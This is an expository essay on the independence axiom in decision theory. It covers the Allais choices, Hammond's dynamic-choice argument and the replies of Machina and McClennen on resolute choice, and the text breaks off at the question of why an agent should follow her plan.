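# The independence axiom and choice over time: Hammond, Machina, McClennen and Buchak

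## The independence axiom and what happens when choices come in sequence

The independence axiom is a principle of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what the outcome will be. According to the axiom, if she prefers gamble A to gamble B, she should also prefer a mixture of A and a third gamble C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, depends on this axiom, but many people violate it even in their considered choices.

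Whether people who break independence are irrational is an old dispute. One of the main arguments against them is that they cannot make sensible plans and keep to them when choices come in sequence. The economist Peter Hammond gave this argument its most formal version in the 1980s. The economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen replied that it rests on a mistaken view of how a rational agent should treat her own past. The philosopher Lara Buchak later built a theory on which breaking independence can be perfectly reasonable. Four gambles that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953 are enough to raise the whole dispute.

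### The axiom

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The prizes of a lottery may themselves be lotteries. To find a lottery's expected utility, give every outcome x a number u(x), its utility, which measures how much the agent wants it. Then multiply each utility by its probability and add up:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

An agent who maximises expected utility always prefers the lottery with the larger probability-weighted sum of utilities. Daniel Bernoulli proposed this rule in 1738 to explain why sensible people will pay only a modest amount to enter a coin-tossing game whose average payoff is infinite, as Starmer recounts in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (2000).

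The agent's choices determine her utilities. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $5 million has a utility of 1, then an agent who is indifferent between $1 million for certain and a three-quarters chance of $5 million has a utility of 3/4 for $1 million. A more cautious agent wants better odds before she gives up the sure million, so her utility for $1 million is higher. Expected utility theory represents an agent's attitude to risk entirely through the shape of her utility function u.

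Now the axiom itself. Write pA + (1 − p)Q for the lottery that yields A with probability p and Q otherwise. Then, for all lotteries A, B and Q and every probability p above zero:

A is at least as good as B if and only if pA + (1 − p)Q is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)Q.

The independence axiom is intuitively appealing. Suppose an agent picks A or B before a coin is tossed. She gets her pick on heads and Q on tails. If the coin lands tails, her pick made no difference. If it lands heads, she can no longer get Q, and only the choice between A and B matters. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who wrote in 1952 that the third prize, here Q, should have no "contaminating" effect on the ranking of the other two. Q can't spoil A the way pickles can spoil ice cream on the same plate, because the agent never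 gets both.

Ordering requires that the agent can rank any two lotteries and that her rankings never run in a circle. Continuity requires that a small enough change in the probabilities never overturns a strict preference. These two weaker axioms guarantee only that some function V gives better lotteries higher numbers. In the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, independence forces V to be the expected utility sum. Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which applies to uncertain events without given probabilities, requires that what two options share in some state should not affect the choice between them. It rests on essentially the same idea as independence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).

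### The Allais choices

Allais asked people to choose twice, once between Options 1 and 2 and once between Options 3 and 4.

- Option 1: $1 million for certain.
- Option 2: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Option 3: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.
- Option 4: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.

He expected many to take Option 1 and then Option 3, and experiments soon bore him out. Later studies found the same pattern with other prizes. Carelessness is a poor explanation, Starmer argues, because careless people should stray from the theory about equally often in each direction, and these departures mostly run one way. People can also give a reason. With a sure million on the table, even a 1% risk of walking away with nothing looks foolish. In the other pair the agent will probably get nothing whatever she does,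 so one extra point of risk seems a small price for a shot at five times the money. (Buchak turns a version of this thought into a theory.)

No utility function fits both choices. Writing M for a million dollars, a preference for Option 1 over Option 2 means

u(1M) > 0.10u(5M) + 0.89u(1M) + 0.01u(0).

Subtract 0.89u(1M) from both sides:

0.11u(1M) > 0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0).

A preference for Option 3 over Option 4 means

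0.10u(5M) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1M) + 0.89u(0).

Subtract 0.89u(0) from both sides:

0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1M).

This reverses the earlier inequality. On the scale where nothing has utility 0 and $5 million has utility 1, taking Option 1 requires u(1M) to be above 10/11, and taking Option 3 requires it to be below 10/11. Making the agent more cautious can't satisfy both requirements, because it only raises u(1M).

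The fraction 10/11 is a clue to what has gone wrong. Let A be $1 million for certain, and let B be a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. All four options turn out to be an 11% chance of A or B, plus an 89% chance of some common prize:

| | 1% | 10% | 89% | As a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | 11% A, 89% $1 million |
| Option 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million | 11% B, 89% $1 million |
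| Option 3 | nothing | $5 million | nothing | 11% B, 89% nothing |
| Option 4 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing | 11% A, 89% nothing |

Independence implies that Option 1 is better than Option 2 exactly when A is better than B, and that Option 4 is better than Option 3 under the same condition. So anyone who takes Option 1 ought to take Option 4. Someone who takes Options 1 and 3 has reversed her ranking of A and B because of the 89% prize, even though that prize is the same for both options within each pair.

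Which of her two choices violates the axiom depends on how she ranks A and B when offered only those two, and the Allais preferences leave this open. If she prefers A, her choice of Option 3 violates it; if she prefers B, her choice of Option 1 does. If she is indifferent, both strict preferences violate the axiom as stated above, although Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, points out that she does not then directly violate weaker versions that apply only when she strictly prefers A or B.

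### Two trees

Etchart (2002) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are about choices an agent makes once and for all, before any of the uncertainty resolves. On that reading, independence relates answers to separate hypothetical questions, and someone with the Allais preferences might dismiss the mismatch between their answers. Howard Raiffa made it harder to dismiss in his 1968 textbook *Decision Analysis* by putting the questions to the same person a few minutes apart.

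An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the agent draws orange, she gets a prize Q. If she draws white, she may choose between A and B. At 8:55 she announces which she would choose if she drew white. At 9:00 she draws a white ball, and at 9:05 she makes her choice.

Raiffa asked whether the chooser's decision between A and B at 9:05 should depend on what an orange ball would have paid, and whether the choice she announces at 8:55 should differ from the one she makes at 9:05. Answering "no" to both seems sensible, but it requires her to announce the same letter whether Q is $1 million or nothing. She must then choose either Options 1 and 4 or Options 2 and 3, which rules out the pair that Allais's subjects favoured.

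Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, uses two decision trees with the same structure. A decision tree is a diagram that shows where the agent chooses, where chance determines what happens next, and the outcomes at the ends.

```
First tree

chance --- 89% (orange) --- $1 million
       \-- 11% (white) ---- agent chooses --- A: $1 million


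\-- B: 10/11 $5 million, 1/11 nothing

Second tree

chance --- 89% (orange) --- nothing
       \-- 11% (white) ---- agent chooses --- A: $1 million


\-- B: 10/11 $5 million, 1/11 nothing
```

A plan specifies what the agent would choose at every choice point. Each tree has a single choice point, so each offers two plans, "A if white" and "B if white". In the first tree, "A if white" gives her the same chances as Option 1, and "B if white" the same as Option 2. In the second tree, "A if white" gives her the same chances as Option 4, and "B if white" the same as Option 3. An agent with the Allais preferences therefore plans to choose A in the first tree and B in the second.

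Then the ball comes up white, and she compares A and B without considering what she would have received if it had been orange. If she prefers A to B, she follows her plan in the first tree, but in the second she planned on B and now takes A. If she prefers B to A, she follows her plan in the second tree, but in the first she planned on A and now takes B. Either way, in one of the trees she abandons the plan she liked best.

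Indifference between A and B only partly avoids the problem. If we add a dollar to each of B's prizes in the first tree, she prefers the improved B to A. But her best plan is still "A if white", provided she more than slightly preferred Option 1 to Option 2, so her plan again conflicts with what she will prefer if white comes up.

The conflict between plan and choice does not depend on Allais's particular prizes. Starmer describes another common pattern, in which people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Consider an agent with these preferences who has a 25% chance of reaching a choice between the sure $3,000 and the 80% gamble, and otherwise gets nothing. Beforehand, she plans to take the gamble, because that plan gives her a 20% chance of $4,000 rather than a 25% chance of $3,000. Once she reaches the choice,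 she prefers the sure money. A similar decision tree exists for any agent who strictly prefers one lottery to another but reverses that preference when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third lottery.

### Three conditions

Three conditions together cause the problem in the two trees, and each side in the later debate keeps some of them and gives up another.

Dynamic consistency means choosing at each later point as one planned, provided nothing unforeseen has happened. In the first tree, an agent who plans on A at 8:55 must take A at 9:05. The white ball doesn't justify changing her mind, because she made the plan for exactly that case.

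Separability means choosing at a later point as if the tree began there. At 9:05 the agent must choose between A and B as she would if nothing had come before that choice. The orange branch can no longer occur and must not affect her, so she must pick the same option in both trees (or be indifferent in both). Machina calls this condition "consequentialism", but Hammond uses that word for a different requirement. McClennen's term "separability" avoids the confusion.

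Reduction means treating a gamble played in several stages as equal to the one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. Under reduction, "B if white" in the first tree counts as Option 2, because 10/11 of 11% is 10% and 1/11 of 11% is 1%. The mixtures in the table above also depend on reduction.

By reduction, an agent with the Allais preferences ranks "A if white" higher in the first tree and "B if white" higher in the second. By dynamic consistency, she then takes A after a white ball in the first tree and B after one in the second. But separability requires her to make the same choice in both. Lotito concludes that anyone with the Allais preferences must violate at least one of reduction, dynamic consistency and separability. Hammond's theorem extends this result from a single pair of trees to decision trees in general.

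### One agent, three ways of choosing

In 1956 the economist Robert Strotz distinguished between myopic and sophisticated choosers among consumers whose tastes change over time. Hammond later illustrated the distinction with a potential addict who would most like to try a drug and then stop, but who knows that once he starts he will want to carry on.

A different agent has the Allais preferences and, in a direct choice, prefers B to A. Her tastes never change. At 8:55 she would already take B over A if offered only those two, and at 9:05 she still ranks Option 1 above Option 2. But by 9:05 she thinks she is making a different comparison. She goes through the first tree, where an orange ball pays $1 million.

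As a myopic chooser, she picks whatever looks best at each point without asking whether she will follow through. At 8:55 she plans "A if white", because that plan amounts to Option 1. When the ball turns out to be white, she compares A with B and takes B. She satisfies separability and reduction but violates dynamic consistency. Her policy as a whole gives her the chances of Option 2, which she ranks below Option 1. She will not notice this 89 times in 100, because the ball will be orange and she will never have to choose between A and B.

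As a sophisticated chooser, she predicts her later choices and picks the best plan among those she will carry out. She foresees at 8:55 that she will take B once she has drawn a white ball, so she rules out "A if white". That leaves "B if white", which she adopts and carries out. She does what she planned, so dynamic consistency holds, and so does separability. But she too ends up with Option 2.

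An onlooker could not tell the myopic chooser from the sophisticated one in this tree, but could if the agent had an earlier move. Suppose that at 8:50 someone offers to bind her to A for a dollar. The myopic chooser declines, since she expects to take A anyway. The sophisticated chooser pays if her preference for Option 1 over Option 2 is worth more than a dollar to her, much as Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast before they pass the sirens. She goes home with $999,999 whatever the colour of the ball, a dollar less than if she had taken A of her own accord.

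In Lotito's classification, the chooser gives up reduction, but McClennen's finer analysis identifies more exactly what she gives up. She can agree that a two-stage gamble with no choices inside it is worth the same as its one-stage equivalent, but she denies that a plan she must carry out in steps is as good as the same plan settled by a single move at the start. If she can settle everything at 8:55, she takes Option 1, but if she must choose again at 9:05, she cannot get Option 1, and only her own later preference prevents it.

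As a resolute chooser, she adopts the plan she judges best at the start and carries it out, even where a fresh look would favour something else. She plans on A at 8:55, draws a white ball, and takes A. She gets Option 1 without paying anyone to bind her, and she satisfies both dynamic consistency and reduction, but she violates separability. If a stranger offered her the same A and B, she would take B, and the two occasions differ only in that she might have drawn an orange ball on the first. Machina and McClennen think that difference can be reason enough to choose differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions what it would mean for her to choose against her own preference at 9:05.

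## Hammond's argument that rational behaviour in decision trees must satisfy independence

Raiffa's urn argument rules out one pattern of choice in one pair of trees. Hammond's 1988 theorem covers every finite decision tree. It assumes three conditions on an agent's behaviour, rather than on her preferences, and shows that an agent who meets them acts on a ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence. The full theorem also covers events that have no given probabilities. *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond 1992) sets out a simpler version with known probabilities, which is enough to cover the Allais choices.

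### The premises

Hammond starts from a behaviour norm, a rule that specifies the acceptable moves at every choice point of every decision tree. Several moves may be acceptable at the same point, but at least one must be.

Hammond then defines two sets of lotteries for each tree T. The feasible set F(T) contains every lottery the agent could get by following some plan. The choice set Φ(T) contains the lotteries she could get by making only acceptable moves. In the first Allais tree, the feasible set contains Options 1 and 2. If the norm allows only A after a white ball, the choice set contains only Option 1. Both sets use overall probabilities, so Hammond's framework assumes reduction.

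His premises are:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The norm covers every logically possible finite tree whose endings come from a given set of consequences. Hammond thinks a complete theory should handle any problem that might conceivably arise, even a purely hypothetical one.
- **Consistency in continuation subtrees.** Cut a tree just before any point and keep that point with everything after it. The cutting is a tree in its own right, and the norm must accept the same moves in it as it accepts at the same choice points of the full tree.
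- **Consequentialism.** If F(T) = F(T′), then Φ(T) = Φ(T′). When two trees make the same lotteries available, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same lotteries in both, whatever the shape of the trees.

Subtree consistency requires the agent to choose after a white ball as she would if the tree began there, so despite its name it amounts to separability. Dynamic consistency follows from Hammond's consequentialism, which requires that choosing in stages give the same result as choosing between whole plans at the start.

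### The proof

Let A, B and Q be any lotteries, and let p be any probability above zero. Call A "at least as good as" B when the norm accepts A in a direct choice between the two. Now build a tree T in which chance leads with probability p to a choice between A and B, and otherwise to Q. (If A and B are the same lottery, there is nothing to prove.)

1. Cutting T just before the choice point leaves a direct choice between A and B. By subtree consistency, the norm accepts A at that point in T exactly when A is at least as good as B.
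2. Taking A gives the agent pA + (1 − p)Q from the tree as a whole, and taking B gives her pB + (1 − p)Q. These two mixtures make up the feasible set of T. The choice set contains the mixture with A exactly when the norm accepts A at the choice point.
3. Let T′ be a one-off choice between the same two mixtures. It has the same feasible set as T, so by consequentialism it has the same choice set.
4. The norm therefore accepts pA + (1 − p)Q in the one-off choice exactly when A is at least as good as B.

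Step 4 is the independence axiom. Unrestricted domain guarantees that the norm applies to T, to its cutting and to T′.

In the Allais trees, p is 11%, and Q is $1 million in one tree and nothing in the other. The part of the tree after a white ball is the same in both, so the norm must accept the same moves there, and the agent's one-off choices must match. If the norm accepts only one move, the agent must choose either Options 1 and 4 or Options 2 and 3, as with Raiffa's questions. If it accepts both moves, all four options are acceptable. A norm that meets the premises therefore cannot accept only Option 1 from the first pair and only Option 3 from the second.

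The premise that the agent with the Allais preferences violates depends on how she chooses. If she would choose B over A directly, then as a myopic or a sophisticated chooser she violates Hammond's consequentialism, because she gets different lotteries in the first tree and the one-off choice. His norm concerns only what she does, so it doesn't distinguish these two ways of choosing here. As a resolute chooser she violates subtree consistency, because she takes A in the full tree but B in the cutting.

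### The ranking, and what is missing for expected utility

The premises also yield the ranking itself. It is complete because the norm must accept something from every pair.

Hammond's argument rules out cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent would take only X from X and Y, only Y from Y and Z, and only Z from Z and X. Offered all three at once, she must find at least one acceptable, say X. Now suppose she can either take Y at once or move on to a choice between Z and X. The feasible set is the same, so X must still be an acceptable result. But at the later choice she would take only Z, so X can never result. If the acceptable option is Y or Z instead, the same contradiction follows from a tree in which the later choice is between that option and the one she would take over it.

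That tree has no chance moves. Consequentialism there equates choosing in two steps with choosing all at once, whereas in the independence proof it equates choosing after a chance move with choosing before it. An agent could accept one of these equations and reject the other. Cubitt (1996), in *Rational Dynamic Choice and Expected Utility Theory*, found that the requirements on sequential choice that support ordering differ from those that support independence. Hammond and Zank (2013), in *Rationality and Dynamic Consistency under Risk and Uncertainty*, follow Cubitt in using dynamic consistency, separability and "reduction of sequential choice", but derive all of these from one consequentialist hypothesis that applies to subtrees as well as whole trees. Someone who wants to keep a transitive ranking and give up independence, as Machina and Buchak do, need not dispute the argument about cycles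 and can reject only the step that equates choosing before a chance move with choosing after it.

Any complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence is consistent with the three premises, including some that no expected utility function can represent. Hammond gives the example of an agent who looks first at the chance of the best outcome and uses the chance of the second-best only to break ties. With the Allais prizes, she takes Options 2 and 3, and she would give up a sure $1 million for any chance of $5 million, however small. She satisfies independence because mixing two lotteries with a common third shrinks the differences between their chances but never reverses them. But no utility function fits her preferences, because $1 million would need a higher utility than nothing, and a small enough chance of $5 million would then have a lower expected utility than a sure $1 million.

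Hammond excludes this agent by adding a continuity condition. It covers a series of trees that differ only in their probabilities, where those probabilities approach positive limits. A move that is acceptable in every tree in the series must also be acceptable at the limit. The agent violates this condition when she chooses between two gambles. One gives equal chances of $5 million and $1 million, and the other gives a slightly better than even chance of $5 million and nothing otherwise. She chooses the second however slight its edge, but switches to the first when the edge disappears. With continuity added, expected utility follows.

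Hammond also prunes every branch that has zero probability. If p were zero in the proof, both mixtures would be Q, so the choice between A and B would not affect the tree's overall lottery. If a norm therefore had to permit both, subtree consistency would require it to permit both in a direct choice too. Since A and B could be any lotteries, it would follow that the agent should be indifferent between all lotteries, a conclusion Hammond calls "unacceptably strong" in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*. The restriction has little effect on the argument about Allais, where every branch has a positive probability.

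### Resolutions and the charge of tautology

Hammond describes subtree consistency as "almost tautological". He argues that once the agent reaches a choice point, she faces only the rest of the tree. If the norm recommended A for that point in the full tree but recommends B in the cutting, the earlier recommendation has no force. So we might as well define the acceptable moves in the full tree as those acceptable in the cutting, which makes subtree consistency true by definition.

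But this definition assumes the point in dispute. Everyone agrees that at 9:05 the agent can choose only between A and B. A resolute chooser thinks the right choice can depend on the plan she made at 8:55 and on what an orange ball would have paid. Defining acceptable behaviour so that it can't depend on the plan or the forgone payoff gives her no reason to change her mind.

Hammond says that if a resolution matters, it belongs among the consequences, along with whether the agent honours it. After a white ball, she would then be choosing between "A, as I resolved" and "B, against my resolution". A stranger who offers her A or B is offering different consequences, so she can take A in one case and B in the other without violating the premise.

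It is hard to know where to stop adding to what counts as a consequence, though. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* gives an example where your preferences depend on whether Barbara would have shouted at you in a situation that never arose. You are not a consequentialist if consequences include only what people actually did, but the paper suggests also including what Barbara would have done, which makes you one. In the same way, what the agent gets after drawing a white ball could include what the orange ball would have paid.

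The philosopher Bernard Williams had already objected that a wide enough notion of consequence makes consequentialism trivial. Hammond accepts this, but answers that the doctrine has meaning once we specify a particular set of consequences. He would rather argue about what belongs in that set than about a doctrine that anyone can turn into a tautology.

This is a fair answer, but it makes the conclusion about Allais depend on how consequences are described. If they are sums of money, the theorem rules out taking Options 1 and 3. If "nothing, after turning down a sure million" is a different consequence from plain "nothing", then Options 2 and 3 no longer share their worst outcome, and taking Options 1 and 3 need not violate independence. Showing that the Allais chooser is irrational therefore requires a further argument that this difference shouldn't matter to her.

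Wider consequences are also hard to reconcile with the unrestricted domain. In the second Allais tree, an agent who draws white, takes B and loses has turned down a sure million. To complete the proof, Hammond needs a one-off choice between Options 3 and 4 with exactly the same endings, but neither option contains a sure million to turn down. If such a tree is impossible, the proof stops at step 3. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2025) mentions joint work with Troccoli Moretti on consequences of roughly this sort, called "menu consequences", which depend on the part of the tree still ahead.

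### Trees the agent never considers

In *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (2019), the economist Brian Hill objects to testing an agent on decision trees that someone else has drawn. He argues that dynamic consistency is about plans, so it should apply only to the contingencies the agent actually envisages and plans for.

In Hill's example, an investor in a drug company that is running trials knows there is a one-third chance that the drug's performance will be regular, but has no separate probabilities for good and bad performance. Position f pays $10 million if performance is regular, and position g pays the same if it is good. If neither position pays on a bad result, she prefers f, which has a known one-third chance of paying. If both also pay $10 million on a bad result, she prefers g, which now has a known two-thirds chance. Daniel Ellsberg made this pattern famous in 1961. It conflicts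 with the sure-thing principle much as the Allais choices conflict with independence.

In the usual argument against her, the company will announce whether performance was bad. If she hears "not bad", she faces the same choice between f and g in both cases, and should have planned accordingly. Hill replies that she may not have expected that announcement. If she thinks the company might also announce nothing, her choice beforehand is a plan for both possibilities, and she may prefer f after one and g after the other. Whichever she prefers beforehand, she also prefers in some situation she planned for. If she does expect to hear only "bad" or "not bad", Hill proves that consistent planning requires beliefs that don't produce the Ellsberg pattern.

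Hill's point has less force against Raiffa's urn, where the chooser knows from the start which choice she may face and knows the probabilities, so she has no vague beliefs to adjust. It still partly defends an agent who only ever faces Options 1 and 2 as a one-off choice, since she never planned for a white ball. Hammond would reply that a complete theory must also cover the hypothetical tree. That seems a reasonable demand on a theory, but it is less obvious that the agent has made a mistake by failing to meet it.

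### Indifference or incomparability

A separate objection concerns Hammond's completeness result. Grilo's forum post *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (2026) summarises Hammond's 1988 paper. Commenting on the post, Anthony DiGiovanni wrote that the theorem seems to show only that we can represent an agent's behaviour as if she had complete preferences, and Grilo agreed. When the norm accepts both members of a pair, Hammond counts them as equally good, but an agent who found them incomparable and picked arbitrarily would behave the same way.

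This is right for a single pair, but across several pairs the two agents can behave differently. Suppose an agent can't compare a job in Paris with a job in Rome, and that adding a dollar to the Paris salary doesn't change this. Choosing between the cities, she accepts either one, with or without the dollar, but she prefers Paris with the dollar to Paris without it. Offered all three jobs at once, she would accept Rome or the better-paid Paris job and reject the worse-paid one. Now suppose she can either take the better-paid Paris job or move on to a choice between Rome and the worse-paid one. Moving on is acceptable, because it can lead to Rome. But once she has moved on, she finds both remaining jobs acceptable, so she may take the worse-paid Paris job, which violates consequentialism. She could avoid this by remembering what she passed up and refusing that job, but then she would violate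 subtree consistency.

The theorem therefore does constrain people who find options incomparable. DiGiovanni's point about deliberation still holds, because an agent's behaviour can fit a complete ranking even if the agent never consulted one.

### Predictable regret

In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) restates his argument in terms of regret, using an example from Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems trifling until he reflects that, if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio. Hammond is concerned with mistakes like this, which the agent could have foreseen, and not with bad luck or mere feelings of regret.

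A "base relation" specifies, for each pair of lotteries, which one, if either, it would be regrettable to choose over the other. Hammond calls base relations "prerational" if some way of behaving yields exactly the non-regrettable lotteries among those available, in every finite tree and from every point onwards. He proves that base relations are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a strong form of the sure-thing principle for events without given probabilities.

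In the first Allais tree, an agent who prefers Option 1 to Option 2 and B to A can't avoid regret both at the start of the tree and at the choice point. If she takes B, she gets Option 2, which is regrettable from the start of the tree because she prefers Option 1. If she takes A, her choice is regrettable from the choice point onwards because she prefers B.

Hammond told Grilo that he regards the 2022 paper as an advance on the 1988 one, and it does give the agent a clearer reason to be dissatisfied by her own standards. But the resolute chooser can reply that after a white ball in the first tree she would regret B, because she had planned on A. Hammond's definitions rule out this reply. Whether an option is regrettable can depend on the lotteries still available, but not on how an earlier chance move with known probabilities might have gone. He writes that actual behaviour is dynamically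 consistent "by construction" and that any inconsistency in the agent's plans is "really irrelevant". Completeness is also part of the definition, since the agent can never regret every available option. The paper also keeps the unrestricted domain and still doesn't settle what should count as a consequence.

Hammond has conceded more about the unrestricted domain. He wrote in 2025 that past work on rationality in decision trees, his own included, is "seriously limited in its relevance", because real agents can't draw the whole tree. A chess player analyses some moves ahead and then has to estimate what the resulting positions are worth. New branches may also appear that nobody could have modelled. Hammond now asks only that the agent maximise expected utility within a cut-down tree, using her own estimates for the parts she has left out. This weaker demand has something in common with Hill's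 focus on the tree the agent has in mind. Independence still holds within the smaller tree, and Hammond again obtains dynamic consistency by construction.

Even in the 1990s, Hammond claimed less for the theorem than its critics sometimes suppose. He wrote that his arguments "do not really justify" expected utility maximisation, but that they do indicate that anyone with a rival theory should explain how to make decisions in sequence as well as one-off choices.

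## Machina and McClennen: letting the past count

Hammond asked anyone with a rival to expected utility theory to explain how to make a sequence of choices. Machina already had such a theory. In *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, Machina (1982) showed that the main concepts and results of expected utility analysis hold without independence, as long as preferences are smooth. Roughly, this means that a straight-line approximation captures the effect of any small shift in the probabilities.

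For an expected utility maximiser, moving a small probability ε from outcome y to outcome x always adds ε(u(x) − u(y)) to the value of a lottery. For an agent with a smooth value function V, the gain is approximately the same expression, but the utilities in it depend on the lottery she starts from. She has a "local" utility function around each lottery, and she ranks small changes to that lottery as an expected utility maximiser with that function would. Many standard results carry over. For example, if all her local utility functions are concave, as a risk-averse expected utility maximiser's utility function is, then she is risk averse too.

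No single utility function fits the Allais choices, because the utility of $1 million would have to be both above and below 10/11. Local utility functions remove the conflict, because the utility of $1 million can be above 10/11 for all mixtures of Options 1 and 2 and below it for all mixtures of Options 3 and 4. The agent then chooses Option 1 over Option 2 and Option 3 over Option 4. In Machina's model, she becomes more cautious as her prospects improve.

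So far this concerns one-off choices. It doesn't tell the agent what to do after she has drawn a white ball.

### Risk already borne

Machina took up that question in 1989. He objected that the sequential argument assumes separability, meaning that the agent cuts away the orange branch at 9:05 and applies her original preferences to whatever is left. But an agent violates independence because what she wants on one branch depends on what the other branches hold. If she has to ignore those branches once chance has ruled them out, she has to accept, a few minutes later, the principle she has already rejected. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, quote Machina's alternative view that risk the agent has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" but is still relevant.

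His method is to leave the orange branch in the calculation with its original probability. In the first tree, the agent who has drawn a white ball compares

V(89% $1 million, 11% A) with V(89% $1 million, 11% B).

These are Options 1 and 2. She prefers Option 1, so she takes A, even if she would take B from a stranger who offered her the same pair. In the second tree the orange branch pays nothing, so she compares Options 4 and 3 and takes B. At 9:05 she uses the same V to compare the same lotteries as at 8:55, so her choice agrees with her plan, and the same holds in any tree.

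It can be sensible to let the past count. Someone choosing dinner may consider what she had for lunch. But she did eat the lunch, whereas the agent with the white ball never received the million assigned to the orange ball. The agent only had a chance of it, and it isn't obvious that a chance still matters once it is gone.

### The mother who won't toss again

The past counts in Machina's best-known example. A mother has two children and one treat, which she can't divide. She is indifferent between giving it to her daughter and giving it to her son, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. This violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as each of them. She tosses, and the daughter wins. The son then reminds his mother that she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. If the mother ignored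 the past, she would have to agree, both now and after the next toss. Instead she tells him that he has had his chance.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain why a second toss would be unfair. If the son gets another toss whenever he loses the first, his overall chance of the treat is three-quarters and his sister's is one-quarter. The first toss is fair only if the mother abides by it. They also consider a case in which a third child could have the whole treat, while tossing a coin between the other two uses up a crumb. Once the coin has landed, giving the treat to the third child would save the crumb, but it would take back the chances the mother gave the other two. Bradley and Stefánsson think she can foresee this, toss the coin anyway, and keep to the result.

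The usual reply is that fairness belongs in the description of the outcome. "My daughter gets the treat after winning a fair toss" is better than "my daughter gets the treat because I picked her". The mother then prefers the toss because both of its outcomes are better, so she doesn't violate independence and has no reason to toss again. Hammond treats resolutions in the same way. Bradley and Stefánsson accept either description. The mother is reasonable on both, although she violates separability if outcomes include only who gets the treat and satisfies it if they also include fairness.

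The example helps the Allais chooser less. The daughter has a claim to the treat once she has won it, but the agent wrongs nobody by taking B after a white ball. Gul and Lantto set the mother aside for this reason, as a case about equity. Bradley and Stefánsson themselves find no comparable lasting benefit in a sequential version of Ellsberg's problem, and they don't recommend sticking to the plan there. An Allais chooser could answer that by taking B she would give up having been certain of a million all along. But she would have to care about that certainty for its own sake, even after it was no longer useful to her.

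### McClennen's four conditions

McClennen reached a similar position by a different route. His 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* splits Hammond's consequentialism into four conditions, which Lotito sets out. Two are dynamic consistency and separability. The other two divide reduction into parts:

- **Simple reduction.** When the agent makes a single choice at the start and chance does the rest, she ranks her plans by the lotteries they lead to.
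- **Coincidence of normal and extensive form.** It makes no difference to her whether she settles a whole plan with one move at the start (the normal form) or has to carry it out step by step (the extensive form).

McClennen proved that the ordering and independence axioms follow from the four conditions together. An agent with the Allais preferences must therefore give up at least one of them, and each of the three ways of choosing gives up a different one:

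| | Simple reduction | Normal and extensive form coincide | Dynamic consistency | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | keeps | keeps | **gives up** | keeps |
| Sophisticated | keeps | **gives up** | keeps | keeps |
| Resolute | keeps | keeps | keeps | **gives up** |

All four conditions look plausible, so McClennen asked which of the three choosers does best by her own standards.

### Paying $1,000 to fix the choice

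The agent from the earlier example prefers Option 1 to Option 2 but would choose B over A in a direct choice. Before the draw in the first tree, she again gets an offer to bind her to A, this time for $1,000.

| | Orange ball (89%) | White ball (11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, with A fixed | $999,000 | $999,000 |
| Don't pay, take A | $1 million | $1 million |
| Don't pay, take B | $1 million | 10/11 chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

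As before, the myopic chooser declines to pay and ends up with Option 2, while the sophisticated chooser pays if she prefers a sure $999,000 to Option 2. If she pays, she has chosen a dominated plan, because keeping the $1,000 and taking A would have left her $1,000 richer whatever the colour of the ball.

The resolute chooser keeps her $1,000 and takes A. She ends up with $1 million for certain, which is what all three of them wanted at the start.

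In other trees, the myopic chooser wastes money. McClennen's example is an agent who prefers a sure $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. She can enter a tree that gives her a 34% chance of choosing between the sure $2,400 and the 33/34 gamble, and otherwise pays nothing. If she declines, she gets a 34% chance of $2,401 and otherwise $1. The myopic chooser enters, intending to gamble, but takes the $2,400 when she gets the choice. Declining would have given her the same chances with an extra dollar either way. The sophisticated chooser declines. The resolute chooser enters, gambles as planned, and gets the 33% chance of $2,500 that she wanted most.

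These examples make a good case for being resolute if you have such preferences, but they don't show that the preferences are reasonable. An expected utility maximiser wouldn't pay the $1,000 either. If she preferred B to A, she would also prefer Option 2 to Option 1, and she would happily take B.

### Why follow the plan?

At 9:05 the ball is white, and the agent would rather have B. Nobody will punish her for taking it, so why should she stick to the plan she made ten minutes ago?

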